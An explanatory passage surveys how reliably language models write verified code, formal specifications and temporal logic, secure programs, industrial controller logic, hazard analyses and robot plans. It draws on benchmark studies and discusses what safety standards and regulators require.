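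| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column, and no single model achieved them. The low Lean score is less discouraging than it looks, because the models received the state of their proof only five times per task, while a person working in Lean sees it constantly.

Better access to Lean has since made a large difference. VERINA has 189 Lean problems that people wrote or checked, and it scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In 2025 OpenAI's o3, with one attempt, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but proved supplied code correct for only 4.9%. By August 2026, agents that could run Lean and read its output were solving most of the same problems. They were given the specification, but had to write the program as well as the proof. *P³* (2026) reports 59.3%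 for Gemini 3 Pro working this way and 72.0% when it planned the program and the proof together. Joint planning plausibly helps because a task usually has several correct programs, and some are much easier to prove correct than others.

### Half of the specifications were wrong

CLEVER was meant to test the whole process. Thakur and colleagues rewrote 161 HumanEval problems for Lean, and a model starting from the English description had to complete four steps:

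1. Write a formal specification.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the hidden specification.

In 2025 the best systems completed all four steps for one problem out of 161, within a limit of ten minutes.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Under CLEVER's own rules, the best agent completed 59 problems. But the agents repeatedly reported that the hidden specifications were wrong. The researchers examined these reports, found 80 of the 161 specifications faulty, and sent their findings to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them.

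These specifications had been prepared with care, each taking about 25 minutes to write and another 15 for a second person to review. In 48 of the 80, the writer had misused Lean's notation. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" for "if P then Q", which turns a requirement on some inputs into a requirement on all of them. In others, the writer had misread the English. Two problems, one of them already among the 80, were also infeasible because they depended on unsolved mathematics, including the Collatz conjecture.

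On the 78 problems with a sound specification and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a program for 72 (92.3%). When the agents could work from their own specifications, Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%), counting only specifications that were a defensible reading of the English. The second figure is less reliable because the agent itself judged what was defensible, though the researchers inspected its work.

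The errors came to light mainly when an agent compared two specifications of the same task. The proofs alone did not expose most of them, and Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications, usually ones that were too weak. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem in a small sample of successful vericoding answers, where about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

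### From English to temporal logic

A specification like the one for FindLargest describes a single result. Controllers, servers and other programs that run indefinitely need specifications that describe what happens over time, which engineers often write in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its main operators are G ("at every moment from now on"), F ("now or at some later moment") and X ("at the next moment").

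The table shows a correct translation of the requirement "every request gets a response" into a formula, along with three plausible wrong ones. The last two columns show whether each formula holds for each of two systems that receive requests only occasionally.

| Formula | Meaning | System that answers only the first of two requests | System that answers every request two moments later |
|---|---|---|---|
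| G(request → F response) | after each request, a response sooner or later | rejects | accepts |
| F request → F response | if there is ever a request, there is at some time a response | accepts | accepts |
| G(request ∧ F response) | there is a request at every moment, and always a response to come | rejects | rejects |
| G(request → X response) | a response exactly one moment after each request | rejects | rejects |

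The second formula is too weak, so it accepts a broken system. The third uses "and" in place of "if", the same mistake as in CLEVER's specifications, and rejects a system that works. All four are well-formed, and software can check a system against any of them. The software can't detect that the author meant a different formula, because the intended meaning exists only in the English sentence and in the minds of the people who wrote it. Even the first formula may be wrong if the customer wanted a response within two seconds, since it permits a delay of any length.

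Industrial requirements are longer than this and leave more unsaid. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) attributes the errors of models such as GPT-4o to implied timing, nested conditions and project-specific facts. It has the model break each sentence into a structured intermediate form before writing any logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks models to explain which phrase of the requirement corresponds to which part of the formula, and compares the formulas with translations that people wrote beforehand. These explanations help a reviewer find mistakes but do not replace the review.

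The same difficulty arises when the starting point is existing code. *Specula* (2026) has agents write models of real systems in TLA+, a specification language, so that a program called a model checker can explore the states each model can reach. Agents can produce TLA+ models that reproduce known bugs, but on their own they often omitted important behaviour or allowed states that the real system never enters. For well-known protocols, they tended to write the textbook rules even where the code deliberately departed from them. Specula therefore compares the model with the running code and returns each discrepancy to the agent. This comparison catches errors about what the system does, but not about what it should do.

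### Theorems and software

AI systems have made faster progress on mathematical proofs. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which in 2025 proved 99.6% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems on which the best score had been about 50% a year earlier. Together with a geometry program, it also solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of results that had been open research questions.

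These successes transfer only partly to software. A mathematician who asks for a proof usually starts with a statement that others have read and agree on. The statement must be translated into Lean, and the translation can be wrong, but it is often a few lines long and experts can inspect it. Once Lean accepts the proof, the job is finished.

A new program has no such agreed statement. Somebody has to work out what users need, including cases they never thought to mention, and then describe the machine and surroundings the program will run in. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls the two possible failures the requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people want, and the model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. It gives the example of a program that stores values and returns them on request. If the requirements don't say that it must keep arbitrary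 values, and the checks use only predictable ones, a program that recomputes the values instead of storing them would pass. The paper argues that in a changing world no proof can show that either gap is closed.

### How the early doubts stand

The doubts about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 concerned both halves of the work. On the proof side, GPT-3.5 could barely write Dafny, GPT-4 Turbo restored the hints for fewer than half of the programs that needed them, and neither model found loop invariants reliably. Later models have largely removed this doubt for single functions, first in Dafny and by 2026 in Lean. The doubt remains for larger programs. The problems in VERINA and CLEVER have short solutions, while seL4's proof took a group of experts years.

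Misu and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 would readily leave out postconditions, and Loughridge and colleagues noted that their own benchmark didn't test whether a model could turn English into a specification. For a short function with a clear description, today's best agents can do this, and on CLEVER they did it more reliably than the people who wrote the reference answers. They can't recover a requirement that nobody has stated. Human engineers have the same problem, so it is no longer much of an argument that language models in particular are unsuited to the work. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so a person who knows what the software is for still has to read that specification.

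## Can their code and plans be trusted in safety-critical systems?

Software is safety-critical if a fault in it could injure or kill people or do serious damage. Examples are programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces or close a valve when a chemical reactor overheats. Before such a program enters service, its developer has to give a regulator or an independent assessor evidence that this particular program is safe. Even a very high benchmark score can't replace that evidence, because the score is evidence about the model that wrote the program.

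### What aviation and industrial standards require

DO-178C is the standard that aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept for software on board aircraft. Its five levels range from E, for software whose faults would not affect safety, to A, for software whose faults could cause a crash. At level A, the developer must meet 71 objectives. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and must account for any code that serves no requirement. Someone other than the author must verify much of the work.

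Level A also requires a thorough kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose that a program may apply a brake only if A is true and either B or C is true. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself:

| Test | A | B | C | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | allowed |
| 2 | false | true | false | refused |
| 3 | true | false | false | refused |
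| 4 | true | false | true | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes each time.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that works continuously, the lowest level allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest allows at most one per 100 million. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Both sets of rules concentrate on how people develop and check software, because failures this rare are almost impossible to measure by testing.

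### What a perfect score would show

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model that solved all of them could still fail up to about 1.8% of similar problems, or one in 55.

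By the same rule, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

The two rates also have different units: failures per program written for HumanEval, and failures per hour of use for the aviation target. A faulty program may run for years before an input exposes the fault. The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real use, and short Python exercises, some of which the model may have memorised, are weak evidence about flight control.

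### Vulnerabilities in generated code

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Ordinary tests seldom reveal one because they use ordinary inputs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies found vulnerabilities in about 40% of programs by GitHub Copilot. It also cites an early study in which ChatGPT wrote only 5 of 21 programs securely at the first attempt. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to correct the faults, it made seven more programs secure, which left nine vulnerable.

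Such percentages depend heavily on the tasks and on how researchers look for flaws. In one set of Copilot programs, an automatic scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used 81 prompts aimed at common weaknesses and found at least 73% of the resulting Python snippets vulnerable, across seven tools including GPT-4o. Another study found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 websites that GPT-4 wrote in PHP. Each study measured something different, so these figures don't form a trend.

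Santos de Moura and colleagues measured the trend by giving 32 models from 2024 to 2026 the same 119 tasks in five programming languages, with 100 attempts at each. The prompts did not mention security. Software tested whether each program worked, then ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The table gives the percentage of programs that worked but failed the security test. The researchers report the figures for the newest models, and the others are calculated from the changes they give.

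| Company | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 30 (GPT-4o) | about 10 (GPT-5) | 13 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | about 31 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | about 24 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

For OpenAI's models, security improved much faster than the ability to write working code. Google's newest Gemini model wrote working programs 94% of the time, up from 69%. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by about the same number of points, so the gap between the two shares hardly changed, but the insecure share of Gemini's working programs fell from about 44% to 30%. All seven model families narrowed the gap by at least one measure, but none closed it.

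Some weaknesses have persisted in nearly every model. The programs they write often copy a user's message into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. Newer models also make some mistakes that older ones avoided. When asked for code to search a text, earlier models wrote a plain search, but several of the newest let the user supply a complex search pattern, which an attacker can design to overload the computer.

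The libraries that generated code uses can prevent some faults. When programs had to check a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library reads a signed token only if the code names the permitted algorithm, so almost every program named one.

A model's score for writing correct code is a poor guide to how secure that code is. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's code was the most correct but less secure than that of StarCoder, an open model for programming. However, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that tools built on language models increasingly find unknown vulnerabilities in software that experts have already tested heavily. These tools could also check generated code, so there is a case for using them in review.

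### Code for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small computer that controls factory equipment. It repeats one cycle, called a scan, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. Engineers often program it in a language called Structured Text.

In *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation*, Koziolek, Gruener and Ashiwal (2023), researchers at the engineering company ABB, tested GPT-4 on 100 requests typical of control engineering. It often wrote valid Structured Text, and its answers showed a good deal of knowledge of industrial processes. It also found and fixed four faults in code from GPT-3.5. But some of its own programs were faulty. A traffic-light program never switched on the yellow light, partly because the request was vague. A program for a communication protocol left out two permitted state changes, and one for a mathematical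 transform used a data type and an operator that Structured Text lacks. The researchers rated the answers themselves and compiled only a few of the programs, so the study is weak evidence of how often the code would have worked.

A later study, *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), ran programs by eight models and compared them with reference programs after every scan. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly. GPT-4o, for example, made a mistake in a shift register, which should move each of four bits one place along and put a new bit in front. Adding a 0 to 1111 should give 0111. GPT-4o's program overwrote the first bit before copying it to the second, so the 0 spread through all four places and gave 0000. Two scans later a reset made the outputs correct again, so a test that checked only the final scan would have passed the program.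 Such a test would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs that the researchers examined closely.

A controller also has to account for how machines respond. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to simulated factory equipment. In one example, a program signals a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its normal range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding the workpiece.

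The next table shows their results, in percent, for tasks that involve moving workpieces. The hard tasks have several jobs that share equipment. The last column covers only programs that could run.

| Model | Easy tasks completed | Medium tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Safety violations on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.4 | 74.7 | 22.1 | 54.8 |
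| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 93.1 | 27.9 | 32.2 |

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4o, but it still failed almost three-quarters of the time on hard tasks, and about a third of its runs broke a safety rule. The models had one attempt and no tools, and nobody has compared the simulated machines with measurements from real ones.

### Hazard analysis

Before engineers design safeguards, they list the ways a system could cause harm. In one common method, STPA, they take every command a controller can give and ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

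Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, put 78 such questions to ChatGPT about three versions of a water heater and judged every word of the answers. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something wrong in 59%. The share of words in incorrect statements rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to about 36% for the most complex. One of ChatGPT's answers was that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out, although cold water cools the tank. Most safety-critical systems are far more complex than these heaters, so answers about them may contain even more errors.

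ChatGPT did better when experts worked with it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared its analyses of an emergency braking system and an electricity network with analyses published by human experts. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from one request, it found some new dangers but missed others on the experts' lists. When experts led it through each step and checked its answers before continuing, the combined result covered everything on those lists and more. This took much more time and skill, and the result depended partly on what the experts judged correct.

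The newest models are still weak at judging how serious a hazard is. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a safety level. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,000 cases from real car projects, all involving unintended acceleration.

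The models usually identified the people at risk, but GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score on the safety levels, assigned the right one in only 41.5% of cases. Two human engineers agreed on about 90% of the ratings when they reviewed the reference answers. The comparison favours the engineers, because they were reviewing existing answers, but the difference is large. With worked examples alone, the models gave no safety level to 14.9% of the cases that needed one. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the share rose to 41.0%. This is the most dangerous kind of error here, because it removes the extra safety requirements.

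### Robot task plans

A robot can carry out a valid plan and still hurt someone. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine designs of household robot agent, all using GPT-4, in a simulated home. Some instructions were openly hazardous, such as breaking a vase. The most cautious design refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions, and most refused none. Refusal is a debatable standard for safety, because an owner may have a good reason to break a vase.

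The longer tasks are better evidence because they included an explicit safety requirement, such as turning off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. The best design completed 70% of these tasks safely, and five of the nine left more than half unfinished. The researchers also had GPT-4 inspect each step before the robot took it, which stopped some dangerous actions but also blocked many harmless ones. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that an agent with several built-in safety checks refused more unsafe tasks than earlier designs when all used GPT-4o.

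Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested the ability to plan separately from the ability to avoid danger. They gave 23 models problems in PDDL that described the situation but not which actions were dangerous. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or in a closed drawer would achieve the goal, and an ordinary plan validator would accept either. The researchers' validator also applied hidden rules about danger, so it rejected plans that left the knife on the table.

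Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the problems, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 did best, with valid plans for 99.5% of the problems, of which 81.4% were safe. Among open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, stayed between 38% and 57%. Across all the models, the results closely followed the formula

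S ≈ F × I,

where S is the share of problems with a valid and safe plan, F is the share with a valid plan, and I is the share in which the model avoided danger. Llama 3.1 405B had an F of 52.5% and an I of 52.0%, which gives an S of about 27%. A model can therefore score higher on safe planning just because more of its plans work, even if it is no better at noticing danger.

### The case for supervised use

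When OpenAI released GPT-4, it warned that "great care should be taken when using language model outputs," particularly where the stakes are high. Depending on the application, it suggested human review, giving the model additional context, or avoiding high-stakes uses altogether.

The main argument for supervised use is that safety depends on the finished program or plan, whoever wrote it. Human programmers also make mistakes, which is why the standards require so much checking. If the checks are good enough, a bad draft from a model wastes some time but is caught before it can hurt anyone.

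One safeguard is to limit what a model can make a machine do. Many robot planners let the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, and a system called SayCan also takes into account whether the robot can carry out each one. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) points out that a plan can be relevant and feasible but still unsafe in a particular scene. For example, placing an object on a table is a reasonable action to allow in general, but it may be dangerous if the object is a knife and a child is in the room. Someone therefore has to anticipate such situations and set limits that account for them.

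Another safeguard is to run only output that separate software has accepted. In *SLoSa* (2026), a robot arm moves blocks only after a verifier has confirmed that the plan meets the stated safety rules. The rules did not cover collisions, and some attempts still failed because the arm placed a block badly. A second model wrote the formal problem from photographs, so if it misread one, the verifier would check the plan against the wrong starting position.

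Checking has had mixed results for controller code. LLM4PLC, which combines a language model with a compiler, formal verification and human guidance, raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). But *AutoPLC* (2024) tested a fully automatic version that did worse than GPT-4o alone, partly because GPT-4o had trouble writing valid specifications for the verifier. Chen, Hu and colleagues had more success with tests that a model wrote separately, before any code existed. Combined with several drafts and compiler repairs, these tests raised the pass rate from 74.6% to 83.3%. That is useful for drafting, but still far from what a safety standard requires.

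### Why the safeguards can fail together

Two checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model misreads the requirements for 4% of programs and an independent reviewer misses 10% of the resulting faults. Only 0.4% of programs then pass with such a fault. If the programs are instead checked by tests that the same model wrote from the same misreading, all 4% pass.

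Kim and colleagues found a case in which a program passed its checks because the checks contained the same mistake as the program. A system built on GPT-5.5 wrote both a program to hand a workpiece to a receiver and the properties it was checked against. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant, the receiver could confirm this only after the gripper had let go, so the machine waited forever. Four methods that added checks of this sort to GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the model alone.

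Human reviewers can provide the missing independence, but they miss errors that look plausible. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. Novices in particular overestimated the assistant's reliability and spent less time checking its work. The faulty statistical program that GPT-4 wrote for Poldrack and colleagues would have got past most reviewers.

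Models can therefore help draft code, suggest hazards and look for vulnerabilities, as long as the evidence of safety comes from elsewhere. Someone who understands the system has to write or approve the requirements without relying on the model's interpretation, and the tests have to include the physical equipment. These checks reduce the time the model saves, and Koziolek and colleagues noted that an experienced engineer may write short controller programs faster without it.

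### Regulators on AI-written code and learned components

Existing standards treat code written by a model differently from a model that runs inside the product. Engineers can read generated code, test it and trace it to requirements, as they can with any other code. DO-178C doesn't forbid generated code. It requires developers to qualify a tool, meaning to show that it is dependable, only when they rely on its output without verifying it. No one could realistically qualify GPT-4, so a developer who used it would have to verify everything it wrote.

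A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, is harder to fit into this system because its behaviour comes from training data, and no line of code corresponds to a particular requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in systems at its three highest safety levels. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, with detailed guidance on how developers could show that components trained on data are trustworthy. The following month, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries jointly advised operators of industrial control systems to keep people overseeing any AI they use and to build in ways for the equipment to fail safely.
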